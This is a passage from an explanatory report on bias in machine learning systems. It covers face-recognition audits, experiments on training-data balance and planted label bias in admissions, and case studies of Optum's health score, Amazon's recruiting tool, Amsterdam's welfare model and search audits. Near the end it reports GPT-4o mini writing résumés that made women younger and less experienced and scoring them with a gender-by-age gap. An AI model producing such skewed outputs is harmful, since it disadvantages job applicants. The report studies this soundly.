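The African parliaments' photographs were generally of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed South Africa separately, where the pictures were good and the members varied widely in skin type. The pattern was the same, and all the mistakes Microsoft's classifier made there were on darker-skinned women.

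These results show that the programs worked badly for darker-skinned women, but not why. The companies didn't say what training data they used, and Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't retrain the programs with different data. They suggested that the training data might have had few examples of facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people.

The study provides stronger evidence about under-representation in test data. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. IBM's program made mistakes on 12.1 percent of the parliamentarians. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, its overall error rate on IJB-A's mix of people would have been 5.1 percent. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged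 groups mainly for testing, and warn against treating their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), found that the three companies had since reduced their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't covered, misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The three companies' improvement shows that the large errors were avoidable, but it could have come from changes to their models, their data or both.

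In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained a neural network 42 times with different proportions of men and women. The network's task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The smallest gap in accuracy came from an unequal mixture, but that mixture didn't give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

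*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) gives figures for such an experiment in which every training set was the same size. On one set of photographs of white people, the accuracies were as follows:

| Women in training data | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 75% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
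| 100% | 97.7% | 90.9% |

Most of the loss came from removing a group completely. Results for men fell by 0.6 points when their share of the training data dropped from half to a quarter, and by another 7.7 when they were removed entirely. The Adult results for women show the same pattern, barely changing when 80 percent of the women were removed but changing a lot when all of them were. The face experiment didn't test shares between 25 percent and zero, where many real minorities would be.

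A model trained on one group can work for another if the features relate to the outcome in the same way. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a model would transfer this way. They trained models on images and online comments, then continued training on different mixtures of two groups, from all one group to all the other, keeping the total number of examples constant. The share of older patients in this further training made no difference to a chest X-ray model's accuracy on older patients. A skin image model, however, was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included none of them.

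Alloula and colleagues found that how differently the model represented the two groups predicted which groups would benefit from more data. They compared the groups' embeddings for cases with the same correct label. The further apart the embeddings were, the more the mixture of training data mattered. Three common explanations failed to predict the benefit: the group's rarity in the original training data, the original model's poor performance on it, and an imbalance in its labels.

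One experiment used a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so a model trained on red digits also works on green ones. But a model trained only on digits below 5 hasn't learned what a 7 looks like. Accuracy depended strongly on the mixture of high and low digits and hardly at all on the mixture of colours.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the training mixture can affect a group's accuracy when only the model's last layer changes. Among cases with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of embeddings. If two training mixtures produce models with the same overall accuracy, the models' accuracy on either group can differ by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.02, for example, the two models can differ by at most 4 percentage points on either group.

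In tests with two large radiology models, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. Most of the effects were modest. The groupings were also coarse, so a finding that the share of white patients doesn't matter is weak evidence about any particular ethnic group among the other patients.

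Adding people to the training data can also change more than a group's size. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) started with 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and added patients from others. Adding more patients from a group did not reliably improve predictions for that group, and choosing the hospital with the most patients from that group was a poor strategy, possibly because hospitals treat patients and keep records differently.

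The claim that under-representation matters less than people think therefore seems right for data like the Adult census records, where the features are ready-made and mean much the same for everyone. It is less reliable when a model has to learn which details matter from raw images, or when a group is almost or entirely absent. None of these experiments supports the common assumption that equal numbers of examples from each group will produce equal accuracy.

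### A planted bias in university admissions

Hiring and admissions rely on long documents, which can reveal much more about a person than a census record. Isley and colleagues tested the effect of label bias on such documents, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for 2025–26. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. For the experiment, they treated these scores as correct, then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by random amounts averaging *b* points. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, so the planted difference between men and women reached an average of 5 points. This was a very large bias, since most real scores were between 10 and 17.

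The researchers used a commercial model to turn each applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers, and trained a ridge regression to predict the distorted scores. They then simulated admitting the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores, about 222 people.

The model never received the applicants' sex, but it could be inferred from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent. As *b* increased, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, to effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model replaced better-qualified women with less-qualified men. The decomposition in the discussion of biased labels predicts that at *b* = 2.5 the male version of an application should score about 3.9 points higher than the female one (5 × 0.91 − 0.64), and the measured correspondence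 gaps broadly followed such predictions.

### Four ways to keep the bias out

Isley and colleagues tested four remedies on the same applications. All four change the information the model has about an applicant without requiring better labels.

Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other signs of sex with neutral wording before the text is turned into an embedding. For example, "She captained the women's team" might become "They captained the team". This guarantees a correspondence gap of zero, but subtler clues in the text still predict sex with an AUC of 81.3 percent, so label bias still affects real women.

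Orthogonalisation adjusts the numerical features instead of the text, changing each one until it has no correlation with sex. This pushes the model towards selecting men and women at equal rates, whatever their qualifications. The method admitted a class with lower true scores than the rubric method described below, and it left a moderate correspondence gap. The gap probably remains because, if the women have better qualifications on average, the model can give both sexes the same average prediction only by scoring a given file lower when it belongs to a woman.

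Marginalisation has the model score the male and female versions of each file, then takes a weighted average. If the male version gets 13 points and the female version 12, equal weights give the applicant 12.5 whichever sex they are. This also guarantees a correspondence gap of zero, and it generally worked better than redaction and orthogonalisation. Its weakness was clearest when there was no planted bias, where it made the model underrate women. The original model's 0.64-point advantage for female versions probably made up for qualifications that the embeddings had missed, and averaging removed the advantage without supplying those qualifications. The officers' own scores showed no clear preference for either sex. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41).

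Isley and colleagues developed the fourth remedy, which replaces the embeddings with a rubric, a list of things that admissions officers consider relevant. The rubric had 396 items: 335 from transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model filled in the items from each application, and a ridge regression set their weights. These items predicted applicants' sex with an AUC of only 61.7 percent.

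At every level of planted bias, the rubric model had almost no correspondence gap and admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. When Isley and colleagues instead judged the admitted students by their earlier grades and standardised test results, the model was competitive but not always the best.

They also trained a model on the embeddings and the rubric together. Compared with the rubric alone, this model predicted the distorted scores better but the true scores worse, as the theory of "kitchen sink" models suggests. A developer who had only the distorted scores would have chosen the combined model, despite its lower accuracy on the true scores.

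The main result held with other types of model and another embedding model. It also held when the planted bias favoured white applicants, whose race could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 91.9 percent. A short rubric can pass a correspondence test and still choose students less well. When Isley and colleagues used random subsets of the rubric model's features, the correspondence gap stayed near zero even with a tenth of them, but the admitted class had lower true scores.

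The comparison gave the rubric an advantage. Isley and colleagues based the rubric on the same guide that the officers used to produce the "true" scores, and revised it when its predictions differed greatly from the officers' judgments. A partial check used first-year grades in quantitative courses, which the officers didn't assign. After Isley and colleagues planted a bias in these grades, the rubric model again selected students with higher real grades than the embedding model did. But this check covered only students who had enrolled.

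A rubric also can't correct the weights that a model learns for legitimate criteria. Suppose that women have done more public service and the officers underrate women. Public service will then be associated with lower scores than it deserves, so the model will give it too little weight. Women will lose points even though the rubric contains nothing about sex. In the earlier example, where the labels favoured degrees in business, economics and engineering, the rubric model also learned the wrong weights. As the planted advantage grew, the true scores of the class it admitted eventually fell below those of the embedding model's class.

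Isley and colleagues list several other limits. Writing a good rubric takes a lot of time and expert knowledge. Leaving out group membership may be wrong in medicine, where membership can help predict risk, or in an affirmative action programme. The evidence comes from a single master's programme, and only one family of language models filled in the rubric. A few items changed slightly when the apparent sex of the person in the file changed, so the language model may have introduced some bias of its own.

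### Real bias may take another form

Planted-bias experiments show what a particular distortion does to a model, but not whether employers or admissions officers distort their records in the same way.

The pattern of biased labels can matter as much as their number. Suppose that half of the qualified women in a company's records have outstanding files and half have borderline ones, and that 70 percent of all women with borderline files are qualified. If an experimenter relabels a random 20 percent of the qualified women as unqualified, the records will show 56 percent of the borderline women as qualified, and a classifier that picks the more likely label will still select them. Real managers might label every outstanding woman correctly but give only men the benefit of the doubt on borderline files. If they make the same number of mistakes, all on borderline files, they will mislabel 40 percent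 of the qualified women in that group. The records will then show only 42 percent of the borderline women as qualified, and the classifier will reject them all.

Random removal has a similar weakness. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80 percent of the women from the Adult data, those who remained were still typical of the women in the dataset. A company that has hired few women may have hired unusual ones, or put them all in one department. Its records would then be less informative about women than a random sample of the same size, so the experiment may understate the harm from real under-representation.

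The "undistorted" test data can contain bias too. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data. The COMPAS labels depend on whom the police arrested, and the Adult incomes reflect any pay discrimination in 1994. The gap of 0.08 before any distortion is therefore a baseline for comparison, not the gap a fair dataset would produce.

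## Case studies of deployed systems opened to inspection

Researchers who plant a bias know what caused the resulting gap, but in a deployed system they have to find the cause, and they need access to do it. An outsider may discover that a program selects fewer black patients than white patients without being able to tell whether the reason is a feature, the label, the threshold or a real difference in need. Someone with the inputs, labels and later outcomes can compare people who got the same score, then retrain the model with one part changed.

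### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes' dedicated nurses and extra appointments are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper doesn't name the seller, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Optum, a health services company.

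Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to score each patient for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

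At the 97th percentile of the scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the scores measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score on measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

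To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better program would not necessarily reach 46.5 percent, because the simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which a program can't know in advance.

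The bias came from the label, because the developers had trained the program to predict total medical spending. Its scores looked fair when judged by spending. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average.

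Accurate predictions of cost can be biased measures of need. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five will both cost $8,000, so even a perfect prediction of cost would give them the same score, although the black patient is sicker.

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. Beyond this hospital, *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* also found lower spending on black people among nearly two million members of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in three states.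 The difference persisted when the comparison covered only patients of the same health professionals.

### Changing the label

Spending was an understandable choice of label, since insurance records measure it well and one purpose of care management is to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that these programmes don't reduce spending overall, and mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital. Other labels may therefore suit them better, such as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, or the number of chronic conditions that flare up.

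They trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
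| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. A developer could have defended any of them on accuracy, yet the choice of label could nearly double black patients' share of the group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the program's features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

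Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. It argued that the cost model was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. But in the hospital's data, doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

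New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The 84 percent reduction came from stored data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a new label or whether more of their sickest patients then got help. Choosing the sickest patients also assumes that they benefit most from the care program, which none of these comparisons tested.

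Later work supports this diagnosis. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a 2024 review, Coots, Linn and colleagues criticise attempts to equalise selection rates, since groups can differ in need. They still accept the case against the spending label, because black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They conclude that choosing a label carefully can fix or prevent such bias in at least some circumstances. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a test for choosing between labels, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to find the least biased label in this case.

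The consulting firm Milliman (2020) tested two similar models of its own for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and found no sign of racial bias by the Science study's definition. Milliman sells the models, so an independent test would be more convincing. The formula that sets payments to private Medicare plans also still uses spending as its label, according to *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*. It has a different purpose, which is to pay insurers for their members' expected costs, but it can still pass on past differences in spending.

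### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the most famous example of biased hiring software, but no outside researcher has published an inspection of it. The main public account is Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which was based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They said that a team at Amazon had been building the tool since 2014, and that it gave applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models looked for patterns in résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They learned to give little weight to common technical skills, such as writing various programming languages, and to favour verbs such as "executed" and "captured",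 which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

By 2015, Amazon had realised that its résumé-scoring tool wasn't rating men and women equally for technical jobs. The tool lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results seemed almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

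It is unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Dastin reported that the training data for Amazon's tool consisted of past résumés, but not which label the models predicted. His reporting therefore doesn't establish the usual explanation, that the tool copied Amazon's past hiring. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and describes the word "women's" as a predictor of rejection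 in the hiring record.

The missing label matters because a shortage of women in the data isn't always enough to produce the penalty. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon hired 10 percent of each. Those hiring rates would not lead a model trained to predict hiring to mark down the word "women's", but a lower rate for women could. A model that measured how closely a new résumé resembled those of past employees might mark the word down even with equal hiring rates, because those employees would include 100 men and only 10 women.

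Isley and colleagues' rival explanation is that the labels may have been correct and the word served as a proxy for a missing feature, as in the earlier programming projects example. Biased labels and missing features could also both have contributed.

Deciding between these explanations would require the label, the training résumés and an independent measure of the applicants' ability, none of which is public. The case is good evidence that a résumé model can penalise signs of sex, but weak evidence about why.

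### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated it. Their findings appeared in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in a technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and gave them the aggregate results.

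Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to send to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case was "investigation worthy", a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. The past cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

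The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
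| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants counted as investigation worthy, and with base rates this different, some of the measures had to conflict. The city's chosen measure also made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were about 70 percent more likely to be flagged.

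The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city tested the caseworkers, it found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people, which suggests that the model had not simply copied their bias.

The choice of training cases could explain this reversal. Suppose caseworkers refer Dutch applicants on slight suspicion but non-Dutch applicants only on strong evidence, and 40 of 100 Dutch referrals turn out to be justified, compared with 60 of 100 non-Dutch referrals. A model trained on these referrals will associate the characteristics of non-Dutch applicants with errors, even if both groups make errors equally often. The published totals can't show whether this happened. Biased judgments by the investigators could have had the same effect.

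### The repair and the pilot

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants who were worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other applicants. On earlier applications, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch people. It did not reduce the gap between men and women, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

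Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. The Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, wanted the city to drop the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. The city went ahead and announced in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did.

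A mid-2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22 percent more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, a problem that raising the threshold could have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The applicants may also have changed since the earlier test, or the investigators may have judged them differently.

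In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that going back was also a decision. A fair evaluation would have compared the model's errors with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

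### Comparing the three systems

| System | Source of the bias | How people found it | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | The label, which was spending instead of illness | Researchers compared patients with equal scores | A new label removed 84 percent of the measured bias in stored data |
| Amazon's tool | Unknown; perhaps biased labels, missing features or both | Amazon noticed it, and insiders told Reuters | Amazon neutralised some terms, then abandoned the tool |
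| Smart Check | Not established; perhaps the labels or the choice of training cases | The city tested the model on new applications, and journalists checked the results | Reweighting worked on earlier applications but not in the pilot |

The health researchers could check the label against something closer to illness, and then replace it, because the hospital's records already contained diagnoses and blood tests. Amsterdam had only investigators' judgments, both to train the model and to decide whether its flags were wrong. If the investigators were biased, the city's tests would be biased too, and weighting the cases differently couldn't reveal it.

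Smart Check's reweighted model looked fair on past applications but failed when the city used it on new ones. The health repair could also fail in use, since the published test of its new label relied on stored data too. It has a better chance of lasting because it removed a known cause instead of adjusting the results for particular groups, but only data from hospitals using the new version could confirm that.

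Few systems have received this much scrutiny, and those that have are not a random sample. Amsterdam released its material at once, whereas the journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar records in other investigations. They came to believe that Amsterdam was open because it had worked hard to make its model fair. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amazon's tool became public only because insiders talked. Some organisations open their systems because they have taken unusual care, and others come under scrutiny because something has gone wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of deployed systems are biased.

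## Audits of search engines and job advertising

Few organisations open their systems to outsiders as Amsterdam did, but researchers can audit search engines and job advertising from outside because anyone can type a query or buy an advertisement. They choose a set of queries, profiles or advertisements, record what the system returns or whom the advertisements reach, and compare the results with a benchmark.

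The choice of benchmark can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose 20 of the first 100 pictures for "chief executive" show women. If women are 30 percent of real chief executives but appear in 15 percent of the pictures of chief executives on the web, the search engine under-represents women compared with the job and over-represents them compared with the web.

Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), an early audit, examined the advertisements beside Google searches for people's names. Advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared more often with names given mainly to black babies than with names given mainly to white babies. An employer who looked up an applicant might see such an advertisement even if nobody with that name had ever been arrested. According to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Sweeney's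 method could not separate the effect of Google's software from other possible causes, such as advertisers' bids and users' behaviour.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found that image results exaggerated stereotypes about occupations and under-represented women overall. Changing the proportion of women in the results shifted people's estimates of the real proportion. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later study of image search, gives the size of that shift as about 7 percent. Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) brought the subject to a wider public with examples such as Google searches for "black girls" that had returned pornography.

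### Pictures of a "person"

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) reports how often men and women appear in Google Images results for the word "person". About half the people in most countries are women, so a representative set of pictures should show women about half the time. In August 2021, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis ran the search for 37 countries, using each country's main language and a connection that made the search appear to come from there. The assistant then counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Another assistant repeated the search three months later for 52 countries. About 90 percent of the pictures showed men in Hungary and Turkey, about 50 percent in Iceland and Finland, and about 30 percent in Belgium.

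The share of men was generally higher in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index that covers work, education, health and political power. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about 22% and 25% of the variation, respectively.

The picture counts were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the first and second counts for the 30 countries in both rounds. Random noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation with inequality may be stronger. But unequal countries also differ from equal ones in other ways, perhaps including how many web pages exist in their languages and where those pages get their photographs. The searches can't show which of these differences affected the results.

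These findings show that a search engine can reflect a society's inequality and still misrepresent its population. Turkey's results fit its position in the inequality index, but the pictures are 90 percent male, while the population is about half female.

Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such pictures influence people, in three experiments with 395 participants in total. They used occupations that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), so that participants would have few existing beliefs about them. In the first experiment, 130 people saw what looked like Google results for four occupations. Some sets showed 90 percent men and others showed equal numbers of men and women. For each occupation, the participants then chose between a male and a female job applicant based only on their photographs. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points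 more often after seeing the balanced pictures.

The difference was larger in another experiment, with 128 people, which compared a set of pictures that was 90 percent men with a set that was 70 percent women. The remaining 137 participants judged who was likely to get the job but didn't choose an applicant themselves.

Because Vlasceanu and Amodio assigned the pictures at random, the pictures must have caused these differences. The effect on real recruiters is harder to estimate. A recruiter usually knows the occupation, reads about each applicant's experience and may decide weeks after any image search. But the participants saw only one page of pictures per occupation, while daily users of search engines see thousands.

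### Comparing online pictures with the census

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, ran the most extensive test of whether online pictures match reality. They studied age because it has a true value to compare with the stereotype, unlike a quality such as competence. Their nearly 1.4 million images and videos came from Google results for 3,495 social categories, such as "physicist" and "neighbour", and from existing collections drawn from Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr, YouTube and elsewhere.

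For the Google and Wikipedia categories, 6,392 paid coders sorted faces into seven age groups, with three coders per face. On average, women appeared younger than men by 0.37 of an age group on Google and 0.71 on Wikipedia.

These figures are hard to translate into years, because one age group covers ages 18 to 24 and another covers 35 to 54. Make-up, lighting and retouching could also make women look younger than they are. Another part of the study helps with these problems by using public dates of birth to calculate celebrities' true ages. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's and 3.27 years younger in Wikipedia's. These ages are reliable, but results for film stars are a poor guide to other occupations, such as accounting.

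The other check used text, which can't be retouched like a photograph. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages, the categories most strongly associated with men also tended to be those most strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models had the same pattern.

The comparison with the census is weaker. American census data don't give ages by both sex and occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to five broad industries. Google's pictures showed men as older than women in all five, but in the census women were older in sales, services and production in every year examined. In management, men were older in both sources, but the gap was larger in the pictures.

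Even when every picture is accurate, an industry's average ages in pictures can differ from those in the census. Suppose an industry consists of cashiers, who are all 25, and managers, who are all 50. If 60 percent of the women are cashiers and 60 percent of the men are managers, the median age in the census will be 25 for women and 50 for men. But Guilbeault and colleagues gave each occupation equal weight when they averaged the pictures, so pictures with the correct ages would give an average of 37.5 for both sexes. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the pictures had hidden an age gap. With a different mix of jobs, accurate pictures could seem to exaggerate the gap.

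The evidence for the direction of the distortion is nevertheless fairly convincing, because the distortion appeared in pictures with known ages, in pictures that people coded and in text. The size of the distortion in any particular occupation is uncertain. The age gap was somewhat larger in occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

Much of this distortion probably exists online before a search engine ranks anything. The age gap was larger in Wikipedia's pictures, which didn't depend on Google's ranking, although the Wikipedia data covered only 1,251 categories. A search engine could therefore represent the web accurately and still give users a false impression of the workforce. To find out whether ranking adds to the distortion, researchers would need to compare the top results with a random sample of relevant pictures from the index. Google's current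 results may differ, since the main Google data came from searches in August 2020.

### From pictures to beliefs and résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people who do that job. A control group searched for pictures of objects such as apples and guitars before making similar estimates.

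People who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower for the same occupation than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. This difference doesn't prove that the pictures affected their answers, because the participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may pick a picture of a young woman and give a low age, even if the picture has no effect. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) nevertheless took the difference as causal proof that Google's image search widens the perceived age gap by 5.46 years.

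The control group provides a better comparison. Even without seeing pictures of workers, its members estimated ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as female. The corresponding gap was 0.84 years larger in the group that searched for occupations. That difference is a more plausible estimate of what the search added, though it compares pictures chosen by one group with beliefs stated by another.

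In the last part of the study, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write and score résumés. In June 2024, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for nearly 40,000 résumés in 54 occupations. Most requests included a male or female name. The male and female names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, but the model made women 1.6 years younger than men on average. It also gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience and graduation dates 1.3 years more recent.

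The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to get higher scores, and each year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women, so an extra 30 years would raise a man's score by 1.2 points more than a woman's. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

The scores don't isolate the effect of a name, because the model had written different careers for the men and the women. An older man could have scored well because his invented résumé was better. Correspondence tests of language models avoid this problem by changing only the name.

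### Audits of résumé search

In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) collected results from the recruiter search tools on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering 855,000 candidates. They inferred each candidate's sex and compared the ranks of men and women with similar profiles. The paper's supplement lists the features they took into account, including education, experience, willingness to relocate and how well a candidate's job title and skills matched the query.

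Women ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible features. In controlled experiments, the sites did not appear to use inferred sex directly. The small difference could have come from a proxy feature or from site data that the researchers didn't have, such as how often recruiters had contacted each candidate.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked LinkedIn's 2019 claim that it reordered its results to keep the proportions of men and women close to those in the candidate set. If women are 40 percent of the candidate set, for example, the top 10 should include four women and the top 25 should include ten.

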